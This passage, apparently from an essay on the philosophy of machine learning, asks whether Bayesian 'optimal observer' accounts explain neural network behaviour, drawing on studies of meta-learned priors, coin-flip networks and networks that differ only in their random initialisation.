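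The two accounts have to be compatible, and there is some evidence that they can be. Engineers often shrink a network's weights slightly at each training step, which has roughly the same effect as giving the weights a normal prior centred on zero. (This is Bayesian only in a limited sense, because it favours one probable setting of the weights instead of averaging over hypotheses.) In 2023, McCoy and Griffiths drew many formal languages from a prior defined by a grammar, and trained a recurrent network's starting weights so that it could learn any of them quickly. The network then learned new languages from as little data as a Bayesian model that worked with explicit grammars. This shows that a network can encode such a prior when researchers deliberately train it to, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

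A critic can accept all this and still ask what the Bayesian account explains. Suppose we recorded a network's outputs on a million sequences and found a short formula that fitted them. The formula would predict new outputs but wouldn't explain why the network produces them. If it were (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), we could call it optimal, but that wouldn't identify a cause either. Zednik and Jäkel take this view of ideal observer models used alone. They think such models describe behaviour without explaining it, even when the models also predict what would happen in other circumstances. They don't think it helps that similar mathematics fits many different tasks, because the mechanisms behind those tasks may have nothing in common.

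This seems right when we know only that a network's predictions match the optimal ones, but it is less convincing once retraining has shown what the predictions depend on. Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks respond differently to the same long run of heads because one was trained on coins of every bias and the other on only two coins. That difference in training is a causal explanation, which a formula fitted to either network's outputs would not have provided.

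Showing that behaviour is optimal explains only differences that come from the training problem. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on Markov chains. The networks differed only in their random starts, yet some learned to generalise much sooner than others. The optimum was the same for all 64, so it can't explain this difference. Gibson and colleagues proposed that circuits inside each network compete, which could explain it.
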